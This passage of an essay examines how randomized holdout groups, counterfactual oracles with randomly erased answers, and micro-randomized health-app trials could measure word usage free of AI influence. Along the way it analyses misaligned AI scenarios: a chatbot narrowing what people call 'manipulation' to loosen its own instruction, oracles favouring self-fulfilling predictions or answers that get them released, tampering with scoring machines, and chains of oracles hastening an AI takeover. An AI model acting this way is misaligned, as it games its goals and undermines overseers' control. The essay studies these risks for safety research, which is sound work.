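# Randomized holdout groups and erased answers as ways to measure human usage free of AI influence

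## What uninfluenced usage is and how randomization could reveal it

Some proposals for controlling artificial intelligence define an AI system's goals by what people mean by ordinary words such as "harm", "consent" or "manipulation". This spares engineers from writing definitions that nobody has managed to agree on. But a system that talks with millions of people can change how they use those words, so its designers need to measure what people would have meant without it. Researchers in medicine, economics and online platforms answer similar questions with randomized experiments, in which they withhold something from randomly chosen people, places or times and compare the outcomes.

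Suppose a company instructs its chatbot never to manipulate anyone, and defines manipulation as whatever people call manipulation. For a year, the chatbot tends to describe flattery as ordinary tact when it discusses sales tactics, dating and office politics with its users. By the end of the year, fewer people would call it manipulation when a seller flatters a customer to close a deal, so the chatbot may now flatter customers without breaking its instruction. The chatbot's habit of phrasing is enough to cause this without anyone planning it, although training that rewards the chatbot for complying would also reward it for narrowing what people call manipulation.

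The company has given its chatbot a *deferentially defined goal*, which is a goal stated as "whatever people mean by this word", so its content depends on human usage. *Usage* is how people apply a word to cases, for example the share of people who would call the seller's flattery manipulation. How often people say the word is a separate and weaker measure, since someone can start saying "manipulation" every day and still apply it to the same acts as before. *Uninfluenced usage* is the usage a population would have if the AI had never influenced anyone in it. This rules out good influence as well as bad, so if the chatbot talked people out of a confusion about manipulation, their clearer usage would still count as influenced.

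Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, partly defers to human usage. It tells Claude not to manipulate people in problematic ways and to use its understanding of human ethics to judge which ways are problematic. Where the document uses an ethical term without further explanation, Anthropic intends the term to mean "whatever it normally does when used in that context". But Anthropic leaves the deeper status of ethical terms to "whatever the true meta-ethics ultimately implies", and it also gives a warning sign that doesn't depend on usage, which is influence that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing.

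### Deference

Long before chatbots, philosophers argued that a word's meaning depends partly on the community that uses it. Someone can own a gold ring and care whether it is gold without knowing how to tell. Their word "gold" still refers to gold because other people can tell, a dependence that philosophers call the division of linguistic labor. *Individualism and the mental* (Burge, 1979) extends this point with a patient who wrongly believes that his arthritis has spread to his thigh. His doctor corrects him, because arthritis affects only joints. Burge then imagines the same man, with the same body, sensations and history of words heard and spoken, in a community where doctors and dictionaries also apply "arthritis" to some ailments outside the joints. There, the man's word covers the trouble in his thigh and his belief is not about arthritis, even though the two cases differ only in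 how other people use the word.

How much this matters for the chatbot depends on how its goal defers to human usage. *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024) discusses people who borrow words from AI systems, but its main distinction also applies to an AI that borrows words from people. In *semantic deference*, deferring is part of what the word means. "Manipulation" in the chatbot's instruction would then mean "whatever people call manipulation", and the goal would change whenever usage changed. In *metasemantic deference*, people's usage only settles which property the word picks out, and from then on the word means that property. A goal fixed in this way doesn't change with later usage, so it stays wrong if the chatbot had already influenced the usage that fixed it. Designers therefore need uninfluenced usage in both cases, once for metasemantic deference and continually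 for semantic deference.

### Why the chatbot's own logs cannot supply the baseline

The logs don't show uninfluenced usage, because every conversation includes the chatbot and people wrote their later messages after reading its earlier answers. Surveys from before the launch don't show it either, because uninfluenced usage today would include all the changes people would have made anyway.

Statisticians describe missing comparisons like this one with *potential outcomes*, the outcomes a person would show under each possible treatment. Only one of these outcomes happens, and the rest are counterfactual. *Mediation Analysis with Survival Outcomes* points out that nobody can therefore measure a treatment's effect on a single individual, although an experiment can sometimes estimate the average effect.

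Let z = (z_1, …, z_n) list who in a town of n people has used the chatbot, with z_i = 1 if person i has used it (is *exposed*) and z_i = 0 if not. Then Y_i(z) is person i's usage when the list is z. For the seller's flattery, Y_i(z) is 1 if person i would call it manipulation and 0 otherwise, so the average over the town is the share of people who would. Y_i takes the whole list as input because other people's conversations with the chatbot may also affect person i's usage. *Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes* notes for vaccination that a group of n people has 2^n possible lists, so each person has 2^n potential outcomes, which is more than a million for 20 people.

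Uninfluenced usage is the average of Y_i(0), where **0** is the list with a zero in every place. The list has to include everyone whose conversations could affect usage, such as people in the next town who use the chatbot and then phone their cousins.

Whether data can reveal this average is a question of *identification*. A quantity is identified if, under the study's design and stated assumptions, unlimited data would reveal its true value. *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) separates this question from the more familiar one of how to estimate a quantity from a limited sample. By the paper's test, a quantity is not identified if two different values of it are compatible with exactly the same observations, because no amount of data could distinguish them.

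The logs fail that test. In two hypothetical towns, everyone uses the chatbot and 30 percent of people now call the flattery manipulation. Without the chatbot, the share would have been 60 percent in one town and still 30 percent in the other, yet their logs could be identical. Basse and Bojinov call the set of values that fit the observations the *identification region*. Without further assumptions, the region here runs from 0 to 100 percent, so the logs alone can't narrow down the baseline.

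Suppose a tenth of the town never used the chatbot, and half of that tenth call the flattery manipulation. Suppose also, and this is a large assumption, that the chatbot's users have not influenced them. We still don't know what the other nine tenths would have said without the chatbot. If none of them would have called it manipulation, the baseline is 5 percent, and if all of them would have, it is 95 percent. Basse and Bojinov work through the same arithmetic for missing data in general. Non-users may well differ from users in age, schooling or suspicion of chatbots, so nothing justifies using their answers to fill the gap. If a lottery picked the tenth, however, its members resemble everyone else apart from chance, and the estimate becomes 50 percent instead of a range from 5 to 95. That estimate still depends on the assumption that users have not influenced the non-users.

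### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

Suppose the town has 1,000 adults. A lottery picks 100 who can't use the chatbot, starting on its first day, and the other 900 use it. The 100 are a *holdout group*, a randomly chosen group that experimenters keep from using a system others receive. The figures below are invented. The hidden-answer row is for the same town with no holdout group, after all 1,000 adults have used the chatbot for a year.

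| Quantity | In symbols | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Target: usage when nobody is ever exposed | average of Y_i(0) | 60% |
| Holdout average: usage among unexposed people while others are exposed | average of Y_i(z) over people with z_i = 0 | 50% |
| Usage after one hidden answer | average usage when every earlier answer reached its readers and the latest did not | 28% |
| Exposed–unexposed gap | average over people with z_i = 1, minus average over people with z_i = 0 | 30% − 50% = −20 points |

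The holdout average misses the target by ten points because the 100 people in the holdout group have spent a year talking with the 900 who use the chatbot. Epidemiologists call this a spillover effect, which *Methods for Assessing Spillover in Network-Based Studies of HIV/AIDS Prevention* defines as a comparison of people who did not receive the treatment under two levels of coverage. Here the two levels are no coverage and 90 percent coverage. *10 Things to Know About Spillovers*, a guide from EGAP, a network of field researchers, similarly distinguishes "pure control" units, which are untreated and have no treated neighbors, from untreated units that do have treated neighbors. The target describes a town made up entirely of pure controls, but a town where nine in ten people use the chatbot may not have any.

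Hiding one answer changes even less, because readers miss only that paragraph. They have still read a year of earlier ones when they answer the next question.

Most experimenters want the exposed–unexposed gap, and it has a sound interpretation. Under interference, "the effect on person i" is ambiguous because starting to use the chatbot may affect someone differently depending on whether their friends use it. *Average treatment effects in the presence of unknown interference* (2017) resolves the ambiguity by averaging over all the ways the lottery might have treated everybody else. According to *Rerandomization under Interference* (2026), this average equals the expected difference between the treated and the untreated when each person is assigned by an independent coin flip with the same odds. The gap of −20 points is therefore roughly the chatbot's effect on one more user in a town where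 most people already use it.

The gap doesn't help with the baseline, because subtracting it from the users' 30 percent just gives the holdout average of 50 percent again. A trial can measure the gap more accurately even as its control group becomes a worse baseline. In EGAP's worked example of treated and untreated villages, the error that spillovers cause in the estimated effect shrinks as researchers treat more villages. Spillovers then shift both groups by similar amounts, so the shift cancels when one average is subtracted from the other, but the untreated villages have still shifted. Someone deciding whether to offer a program to one more village can accept that shift, but the designer of a deferentially defined goal needs the uninfluenced level itself.

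### No interference and no carryover

These quantities would match the target under two assumptions. The assumptions are easiest to state using a grid with a row for each person and a column for each week, where a cell contains 1 if the chatbot answered that person that week. In the most general case, described in *Sequentially-Rerandomized Switchback Experiments* (2026), a person's outcome in a given week may depend on every cell in the grid.

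*Interference*, also called spillover, means that one person's outcome depends on whether other people were exposed. If there is no interference, only that person's own row of the grid matters. *Carryover* means that current outcomes depend on earlier exposure. If there is no carryover, only the current column matters, and if there is neither, only the person's cell in that column matters.

People whom the lottery has kept from using the chatbot since the first day have rows of all zeros, so assuming no interference is enough to make the holdout average equal the target. If the experimenters recruit the holdout group from former users, they must also assume no carryover. When the chatbot gives one answer a week to the whole town and the experimenters hide this week's answer from everyone, the column is all zeros, and assuming no carryover is enough. If the chatbot keeps answering other people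 in the meantime, the experimenters must also assume no interference. The exposed–unexposed gap is a difference, not a level, so it cannot equal the target, but under both assumptions subtracting it from the users' average gives the target.

Researchers often settle for weaker assumptions about carryover. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) allows effects to last for a limited number of periods, *m*. If this held for usage, the chatbot could stop answering everyone for more than *m* periods and its earlier influence would disappear. The assumption is natural for a price discount or a delivery algorithm, but much less so for the way people use a word. Someone who has learned from the chatbot to think of flattery as tact doesn't revert when it stops answering, and by then the new usage may have appeared in a training manual or a newspaper column, where people who never used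 the chatbot will learn it. Repeated exposure can also change how people respond. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (Qian, Walton and colleagues, 2021) warns that people who receive frequent phone notifications can stop noticing them, so that the same message has a different effect the hundredth time.

No interference is a reasonable assumption for some outcomes. In an example from *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers*, one baby's weight typically doesn't change because another baby is breastfed. Infection is the standard case where the assumption fails, and *Designs for Vaccine Studies* traces several of the effects that vaccine researchers most want to measure to this failure. Word usage seems closer to infection than to birth weight, because people pick it up from each other. Burge's patient learned the word "arthritis" "from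 casual conversation or reading", and people learn what counts as manipulation the same way. The strength of the interference is an empirical question. EGAP cites a voter-turnout experiment that looked for spillovers within zip codes and found no evidence of them. That result may not carry over to words, because a person can decide whether to vote without consulting anyone but can hardly keep a private meaning for a word that others use.

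Burge's argument adds a problem that vaccine trials don't have. Suppose the holdout group were perfectly isolated, so that its members answered every survey question exactly as they would have without AI influence. If they defer to the wider community about what "manipulation" means, and that community has changed, then what they mean by the word may have changed too. A survey of how individuals apply the word would not detect this change. In Burge's example, the patient's meaning likewise differs between the two communities while everything inside him stays the same.

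A simple holdout trial also cannot test its own assumption that there is no interference. Basse and Bojinov distinguish assumptions that some possible data could refute from assumptions that no data could refute. With one holdout group at one level of coverage, the assumption of no interference is of the second kind, because it is compatible with any pair of averages. For example, 30 and 50 percent fit a town where the holdout group learned nothing from its neighbors as well as they fit the town above. Interference can also make uninfluenced usage impossible to determine from a trial, even with unlimited data.

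### What a designer can randomize

The smallest unit to randomize is the *episode*, a single occasion on which the AI would answer. Health researchers already randomize at this scale. In the trials that Qian and colleagues describe, a phone app randomly decides whether to send a person a suggestion, and repeats this at hundreds or even thousands of moments for the same person. An AI's designers could likewise hide some of its answers from everyone at random, which are called *erasure events*. Episodes are plentiful and easy to randomize, but they are vulnerable to carryover, in which answers people saw earlier still affect their usage when an answer is hidden.

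Randomizing *persons* produces the holdout group. This removes carryover for anyone held out from the start but does not address interference. Randomizing *communities* addresses interference directly. Experimenters vary the *saturation*, the share of a community that is exposed, and compare towns where nobody uses the chatbot with towns where some or most people do. Instead of assuming that people don't influence one another, this design makes the weaker assumption, called *partial interference*, that people in different towns don't. That assumption is more plausible for villages with few roads between them than for people who share a language and the internet.

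Words are the least obvious unit to randomize. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) studies experiments that randomize items, such as products in a shop, instead of customers. For language, the designers would list words and have the chatbot use half of them freely but never explain or apply the other half to anyone. If words had no effect on each other, the withheld half would keep its uninfluenced usage across the whole population, and nobody would have to be kept away from the chatbot. But according to the paper, items in direct competition interfere with each other, as substitute goods do in a pricing experiment. Words also compete. A chatbot that never says "manipulation" but calls more and more acts "persuasion" will widen the usage of "persuasion" and so narrow that of "manipulation". The standard remedy is to group competing items into clusters and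 randomize the clusters. Here that would mean withholding "manipulation", "persuasion", "pressure" and "flattery" together, and the chatbot would then have to avoid manipulating people without ever discussing with them what that involves.

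## The counterfactual oracle: answers erased at random

The idea of hiding an AI's answers at random comes from research on *oracles*, AI systems that only answer questions. People act on those answers, so an oracle can still affect the world, even though it sounds safer than an AI that acts. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I: Single Action Settings* (2019) gives the example of a respected oracle that predicts a company will go bankrupt within a week. The prediction makes investors lose confidence, and the company goes bankrupt. An oracle rewarded for being right therefore has an incentive to choose self-fulfilling predictions.

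Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a remedy that they call the *counterfactual oracle*. They deliberately assume the worst. Their oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, and at least one of its possible answers would lead its operators to release it, which would earn it the highest possible reward. An ordinary oracle would give that answer every time. The operators could switch the oracle off before anyone reads each answer, so that it gained nothing from their reactions, but then it would gain nothing from being right either. The counterfactual oracle earns its reward only on the rare occasions when nobody will ever read the answer:

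1. The operators ask about a measurable quantity F, such as a company's profit next quarter, and the oracle produces an answer o.
2. A random draw decides, with some small probability, whether an *erasure event* E happens.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and the operators shut it down. Only then do they read the answer.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automated system waits until F is known, compares it with the answer and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

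*Understanding Agent Incentives* analyzes this with graphs whose arrows show what affects what. When people read the answer, the reward is zero whatever happens, so no arrow leads to the reward. The reward depends on the answer only when no arrow leads from the answer to the world. The oracle therefore always lacks either the incentive or the ability to influence the world. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws the same design as two copies of the world. People read the answer in one copy, but the reward depends only on the other, where nobody reads it.

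### Why the best answer is E(F | E)

Armstrong and O'Rourke write the reward as

R = I_E · S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 if an erasure event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and S is a *proper scoring rule*. A scoring rule turns a prediction and an outcome into a score. It is proper if the prediction with the highest expected score is the expected value of the outcome, written E(F). Some sensible-looking scores fail this test. Suppose a profit will be 0 with a probability of 60 percent and 10 with a probability of 40 percent, so its expected value is 4. If the penalty is the distance between prediction and outcome, the best prediction is 0. If the penalty is the square of the distance, the best prediction is 4.

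The most common proper scoring rule is the squared penalty, S(F, o) = −(F − o)². Its expected value is −Var(F) − (E(F) − o)², where Var(F) is the variance of F. If the answer has no effect on F, the oracle can only improve the second term, which is best when o = E(F). If people read the answer, both terms may depend on it, and the oracle can also raise its expected score by giving an answer that makes F more predictable.

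The paper gives a recipe for many more proper rules. Any strictly convex differentiable function g yields one:

S_g(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o) · g′(o)

For a given answer o, this score is the height at F of the tangent line to the curve g at o. Because the tangent is straight, the expected score is its height at E(F). Because g curves upward, each tangent lies below the curve except at o, so the highest expected score is g(E(F)), and only the answer o = E(F) reaches it. Choosing g(o) = o² gives the squared penalty again, plus an F² term that the answer can't affect.

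Now let p be the probability of an erasure. The expected reward for answer o is

p · E(S(F, o) | E, o) + (1 − p) · 0

where the vertical bar means "given that". The zero removes every case in which people read the answer. In the remaining cases nobody reads it, so it has no effect on F, and E(F | E, o) = E(F | E) for every o. A proper scoring rule then makes o = E(F | E) the best answer, which is the expected value of F given that nobody sees this prediction. Since p multiplies the expected score of every answer equally, rarer erasures slow down learning without changing the best answer.

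The erasures must be random for this to be useful. If the operators erased only the answers to questions they found dull, E(F | E) would be the expected value of F for dull questions. When erasure is random, the erased questions differ from the others only by chance, so E(F | E) is the average of a potential outcome, the value F would take if the operators hid the answer.

### A simulation with 26 companies

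Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on 26 fictional companies. When an erasure hid the prediction, company i made a profit of 26 − i. When the prediction was public, investors and customers reacted to it, and the profit was 70 percent of that amount plus 60 percent of the prediction. The oracle was a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. It took a company's number as input, returned a predicted profit, and learned only from erased episodes.

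The oracle's squared error fell to zero on the erased episodes but not on the public ones. Company 20, for example, makes 6 if nobody sees a prediction, so the trained oracle predicts 6. When that prediction is public, the company makes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The oracle is off by 1.8, and more training won't reduce this error because it never trains on public outcomes. Across the 26 companies, the public profit is always 1.3 times the prediction, so the average squared error is about 19.

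A public prediction o would come true only if o = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × o, which gives o = 10.5. An oracle that learned from public outcomes would converge to 10.5. It would predict 6 and observe 7.8, then predict 7.8 and observe 8.88, and each round would close two fifths of the remaining distance.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that the counterfactual answer describes the wrong world, since anyone who has read the answer knows that the premise "nobody reads this answer" is false. But if the oracle is asked for a self-confirming answer instead, there may be several. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and 10, 80 and 90 percent would each come true once announced. An oracle that picks one of them determines the startup's chance of success. Heitzig would have the oracle report a range, set by a rule that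 leaves it no choice. If people react to predictions smoothly enough, the range runs from the value with no information to the self-confirming value reached by starting there and asking repeatedly. For company 20, the range would be 6 to 10.5.

An investor in company 20 has good reason to prefer Heitzig's range, but a designer who wants to know what would have happened without the AI has good reason to prefer a prediction for the world in which nobody reads the answer, since that world is closer to the one they are asking about.

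### What the oracle answers about usage

Suppose the chatbot company wants a counterfactual oracle to tell it what "manipulation" means. It can't train the oracle on the question of what share of the town would call the seller's flattery manipulation if AI had never influenced anyone. Armstrong and O'Rourke restrict the questions to quantities that an automated system can score after an erasure. They warn, for example, that asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if someone tests the treatment when an erasure happens. Nobody can survey a town that AI never influenced, so the company has to ask about the result of a survey that will take place, such as the share of the town's adults who will call the flattery manipulation on June 1.

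F is now the share in that survey, and E(F | E) is the share to expect on June 1 if nobody reads this particular answer. The erasure removes only that answer. The people in the survey have read the chatbot's earlier answers, which may still affect them, and they may talk with it about office politics the day before. They also know that the AI exists. In the invented town without a holdout group, a perfectly trained oracle would answer 28 percent, which is the usage after one hidden answer, while uninfluenced usage is 60 percent.

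More erased episodes wouldn't bring the answer closer to 60, because towns with different baselines could produce identical data, as with the chatbot's logs. Unlimited erasures identify E(F | E). If the company also runs the survey after some of the public answers, comparing the two sets of results identifies the effect of publishing one more answer. Neither quantity is enough to determine uninfluenced usage without assuming no carryover and no interference.

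In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes distinguish a world where an oracle's answer stays hidden from a world where the oracle doesn't exist. The world without the oracle is closer to what the company needs, but it is hard to define and harder to train on. If this oracle didn't exist, people would have a reason to build another one, so all oracles have to be impossible in the imagined world. Random erasure can't supply training examples for such a world, because its outcomes are never observed. Rubi and Johannes add that without outcomes to check against, training may favor an easily predicted version of the imagined world over an accurate one.

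The erasures give the company an oracle with no incentive to distort its measurement of usage. The oracle is rewarded for accurate answers about "manipulation", but not for using those answers to narrow the word. The chatbot whose goal depends on the result still has an incentive to narrow the word, and if it does, the oracle will correctly report the narrower usage next month. A holdout group wouldn't remove this incentive either.

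### Training on randomly chosen episodes

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a closely related way to supervise AI systems that act. The Future of Life Institute's *Counterfactual Human Oversight* lists a recommended grant of $50,000 for him to study it. His *Human in counterfactual loop* describes a system that flips a biased coin whenever it needs human feedback. If the coin comes up heads, with a probability of, say, 0.001 percent, the system consults a person, who can think for hours and reply long after the decision. Otherwise it consults nobody. In both cases, the system predicts what the person would say if the coin came up heads, and acts on that prediction.

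At this rate, machines that make a million decisions a day would consult people about ten times a day. Christiano argues against reducing the probability to zero, because people who are almost never consulted may forget what they are supposed to do, and because the system needs some real human judgments to learn from.

As a machine learning method, this differs only slightly from common practice. Engineers usually train a system on labeled examples and then deploy it, after which the world may change and the examples may no longer represent it. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano instead proposes that they label a random subset of the cases the system meets in use, chosen only after the system has made its decisions. If the system can't predict which cases will be chosen, the labeled cases can't differ noticeably from the others, so a system that behaves well on them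 must also behave well on the rest.

Wei Dai explained in a 2019 forum post, *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, that a counterfactual oracle is equivalent to online supervised learning in which an erasure event selects the current episode for training. Wei Dai adds that the oracle must learn from correct answers supplied as labels, have no causal influence on those labels, and keep learning so that it can adjust as the world changes.

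Christiano's guarantee covers a case up to the coin flip. After that, a public answer may change the outcome, but an erased one can't. This is why the simulated oracle was exactly right about company 20 in erased episodes and off by 1.8 in public ones.

The guarantee also doesn't cover whose judgment the system learns. Christiano sees an advantage in the predicted human response being able to change with the environment. For a system that should avoid whatever people call manipulation, that environment includes its own past conversations. An overseer who has spent a year reading that flattery is ordinary tact will probably approve of flattery, and a good predictor will learn to expect that approval. Using a coin flip to decide whether to consult the overseer doesn't remove the AI's earlier influence on the overseer's judgment.

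All these schemes require many questions per label. If the company erases 1 percent of answers, it needs 500,000 questions to get 5,000 labels, and when it is measuring usage, each label also requires a survey. At Christiano's rate of 0.001 percent, it would need 500 million questions. Erasing 10 percent would reduce the number to 50,000, but users would lose one answer in ten. Rubi and Johannes call the procedure expensive and slow, and point out that it gives up opportunities to learn, since the model learns nothing from answers that people read.

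Armstrong and O'Rourke allow operators to put many questions under one erasure event and add up the scores, so the company could ask about 5,000 acts at once and hide all the answers together. But those 5,000 labels would come from the same people in the same week, so a scandal about a local car dealer could shift many of them at once. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a version in which erasures happen only in the "planning world", the model of the world that the system uses to compute its answer. Users would lose no answers, but designers would have no erased episodes to check the model's predictions of what happens when an answer stays hidden.

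### More than one oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke warn operators not to ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure. Call the oracles A and B, and their erasure events E1 and E2. The operators want A to answer E(F | E1, E2), the expected value of F when nobody sees either answer. But A is scored whenever its own answer is erased, and if the operators then ask B, they will usually read its answer. A's best answer is therefore E(F | E1), which mostly describes a world where the operators read B's answer.

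For company 20, the difference is large. Suppose each oracle's answers are erased 1 percent of the time. The operators consult B only after A's answer is erased, and B is scored only when its own answer is erased too, so its best answer is 6. In the other 99 percent of cases, B's answer is public and the company makes 7.8. A's best answer is therefore 0.99 × 7.8 + 0.01 × 6, or about 7.8. If the operators would consult a third oracle after a double erasure, A's best answer rises to about 8.9, and with a fourth oracle it is 9.5. As more replacements are added, A's best answer approaches 10.5, the self-confirming prediction that the design was supposed to prevent.

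Forbidding repeated questions solves this in theory, but Rubi and Johannes expect operators to want all their questions answered, and so to ask again in other words or in smaller pieces. A company that lost the answer about "manipulation" on Monday could easily ask about "manipulative sales tactics" on Tuesday. In a 2019 forum debate about these designs, one participant suggested training the oracle for the case in which all its future answers are erased too, so that asking again would do no harm. But a long run of erasures is extremely rare, and it would frustrate users so much that they might behave quite differently from usual.

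Other people's oracles are harder to deal with, because no single operator can forbid their use. A commenter on Wei Dai's post pointed out that when one oracle's answer is erased, the public can still read the other oracles' answers, so the oracles learn from episodes in which they influence one another. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind both ask counterfactual oracles about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts prices in a world where its own answer stays hidden and the other company's answer is public.

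Suppose two firms publish predictions about company 20, each firm independently erases 1 percent of its answers, and investors react to the average of the predictions they can see. Each oracle's best answer then depends on the other's, and by the same arithmetic, the two are consistent only when both predict about 10.4. That prediction is almost entirely self-confirming, even though both firms have followed the design exactly.

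The firms could fix this by sharing one random draw, so that their erasures coincide and both oracles are scored in a world without either prediction. The best answer for each would again be 6. Sharing a draw also reduces the number of questions needed. If three firms each erase 1 percent of their answers independently, all three erasures coincide once in a million questions, so collecting 5,000 fully hidden episodes would take 5 billion questions. With a shared draw, they coincide once in a hundred, and collecting the same number of episodes would take 500,000 questions.

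For usage, the shared draw would have to include every AI system that might tell people what manipulation is, and the firms would have to recognize when they are answering the same question. That may be feasible for a quarterly profit forecast, but it is much less feasible for a word that comes up in conversations about sales, dating and work, or for models that people have downloaded to their own computers.

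### Chains of oracles across time

Participants in the 2019 debate also worried that oracles could affect each other across time. Suppose an oracle predicts some quantity two days ahead and its answer is erased. If a dangerous AI takes over the world after one day, it controls that quantity when the answer is scored and could make the answer come true. Suppose it does this only for answers that would have led people to build a dangerous AI sooner if they had read them. The oracle then gets its highest score by giving such an answer, and if the answer isn't erased, people read it and build a dangerous AI sooner. This earlier takeover would fall within the two-day window of an oracle that ran a day earlier, and the same reasoning could apply to earlier and earlier oracles.

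This requires several unlikely things. A dangerous AI has to arise even without the message, because the chain can only make the takeover happen sooner. In a world where the answer was erased, that AI also has to spend effort to benefit a different world where the answer wasn't erased, even though it gains nothing in its own world. And the oracle has to predict all this well enough to affect its answer.

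One participant proposed that whenever an oracle that predicts N days ahead has an erasure, people stop using all oracles for N days, with insurance compensating customers for the missing answers. This waiting period prevents chains, because no other oracle can pass the message on before the scoring is finished. A single-step takeover within those N days could still affect the erased oracle. Other suggestions were to predict only a few minutes ahead, or to agree on a date that no oracle's prediction window may include.

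A waiting period would be useful for measuring usage even if no dangerous AI ever arose, because it withholds all answers for a time instead of just one. If the survey takes place after seven days, E(F | E) describes a town that has heard nothing from any oracle for a week. But the company couldn't use a waiting period while asking many separate questions. At 1,000 questions a day and 1 percent erasure, it would have ten erasures on its first day and would spend most of its time waiting. If it asked all its questions in one weekly batch, an erasure would happen about once every two years. People would also need to stop using chatbots during the waiting period, and even then they would keep whatever they had learned before it.

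### Tampering with the score

The derivation assumes that nothing the oracle does can corrupt the automated scoring. In the discussion under Wei Dai's post, Alex Turner objected that this is a large assumption. The score comes from a physical machine in the same world as the oracle, and even if that machine is hard to hack, the operators are still running a system that may look for ways to hack it. The reply was that the operators can keep the attack surface small by storing the answer in a memory buffer, producing the correct label independently, and comparing the two with a simple formula.

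The discussion then turned to what training would produce. One model might try to make its answer match the label, and another might try to make the machine report a good score. The two behave identically in every training episode without tampering, so their scores can't distinguish them. Even a model that only tries to match the label could do so by changing the label. Wei Dai's post originally concluded that such hacking can't happen under the right precautions, but a later note in the post withdraws that conclusion.

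To change the label for a stock price, an oracle would have to move the market or break into a data feed. The label for usage is what people in the town say in a survey, and the chatbot talks with those people every day. If the same model is both the oracle and the chatbot, it influences its labels, and Wei Dai's requirement fails without any hacking. The erasure hides what the model said as an oracle but doesn't stop its conversations as a chatbot.

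### Models that look beyond the current episode

An influenced label creates an incentive only if the model gives up something in one episode to do better in another. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume it doesn't, since their oracle maximizes only the current episode's reward. If a trained model also optimized for reward in later episodes, erasures would no longer remove the incentive to influence people, because answers people read today could make tomorrow's erased questions easier.

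Such a model could reduce its error by making people agree on how to use a word. Suppose the oracle has to predict whether one randomly chosen person will call the flattery "manipulation", with 1 for yes and 0 for no. If a share q of the town would say yes, the best prediction is q and the expected squared error is q(1 − q). This is 0.24 when 60 percent would say yes, 0.20 when 28 percent would, and less than 0.05 when only 5 percent would. An oracle that minimizes its total error over many years therefore does better in a town that agrees about the word, whichever way it agrees. Rubi and Johannes describe the general problem that an oracle can influence which questions people ask and how easy those questions are to answer. They note that an oracle making predictions about a counterfactual world could still do this in the real one.

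Whether training produces such models depends on the training method. One participant in the forum discussion imagined an algorithm that leaves a model unchanged after every success and scrambles all its parameters after every failure. Over enough time, this would tend to select a model that keeps succeeding, including one that arranges its own future successes. Ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its error in the current episode, has no such built-in tendency and would correct a model that sacrificed accuracy now for accuracy later. But it wouldn't correct a model that looks ahead and hasn't yet had to make that sacrifice. Rubi and Johannes think models indifferent to later episodes are more likely, but they know of no way to guarantee this or test for it.

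*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) studied the problem experimentally with a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting is best for the current step and cooperating is best in the long run. The experimenters wanted systems to defect, since defection shows that a system isn't looking ahead. They found that the incentive to look ahead can be strong enough to change a system's behavior. They also built versions in which the short-term and long-term goals agree or are unrelated, to help distinguish a real bias toward the long run from randomness or poor training.

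In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a more recent proposal, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) train a predictor on a fixed dataset, and nothing that happens after people read its answers can affect that training run. The counterfactual oracle, by contrast, keeps learning from erased episodes while in use. Bengio and colleagues prove that the probability of getting a dangerous predictor is at most the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with similar training error, times the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. They argue that both numbers are small, because serious harm would require many coordinated errors and nothing in the training rewards the coordination.

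This argument is less reassuring about usage. A chatbot can narrow the word "manipulation" just through a habit of phrasing, and the result from Bengio and colleagues does not cover harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes. They also allow later training runs to include what people wrote after the predictor came into use. The records are dated, so a later predictor could distinguish old usage from new, but it would still have to infer how usage would have developed without AI.

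## Health-app trials: randomizing the same person many times

For years, researchers who develop health apps have withheld messages at random, much as answers are withheld in an erasure event. HeartSteps, a phone app that encourages inactive adults to walk, is a well-documented case. Its statisticians also defined what such trials measure, and their definition applies to erased answers too.

### The HeartSteps trial

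HeartSteps sends notifications suggesting a few minutes of activity, worded to suit the user's location, the weather and the time of day. Its developers tested these suggestions in a *micro-randomized trial*, which sends or withholds a message at random many times for each participant.

The trial that Qian and colleagues describe lasted 42 days, and each participant chose five times of day when a suggestion might be useful, such as lunch or the evening commute. That made 210 *decision points* per person. At each one, the app had a 30 percent chance of sending a walking suggestion, a 30 percent chance of sending a suggestion to get up and stretch, and a 40 percent chance of sending nothing. It skipped the draw and sent nothing if the person seemed to be driving, was already walking or had turned notifications off. A wristband counted the person's steps over the next 30 minutes. The developers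 first aimed for two suggestions a day, but raised the average to three after people in pilot tests missed about one a day because their phones were in a bag or a coat pocket.

The analysis covers 37 people, who were available at about 80 percent of their decision points, giving roughly 6,200 random draws. On average, a suggestion increased steps in the next half hour by about 14 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from just below zero to 31 percent. Qian and colleagues also let the effect change at a steady rate over the six weeks. They estimated that a suggestion increased steps by 66 percent on the first day and 16 percent on day 21, and reduced them by 21 percent on day 42. The evidence for a decline is strong, but the day 42 estimate is less certain because it assumes the decline continued at the same rate. People may have stopped noticing the notifications or grown tired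 of them.

### The causal excursion effect

By about day 29, when the estimated effect reached zero, a typical participant had received nearly 70 suggestions. The effect of one more suggestion can't be separated from the earlier ones, so the definition of that effect has to take them into account.

Let A_t be 1 if the app sends a suggestion at decision point t and 0 if it doesn't. Let Ā_(t−1) be the whole sequence of earlier draws, A_1 to A_(t−1), and let Y_(t+1) be the number of steps in the half hour after t. For people who are available at t, the *causal excursion effect* is

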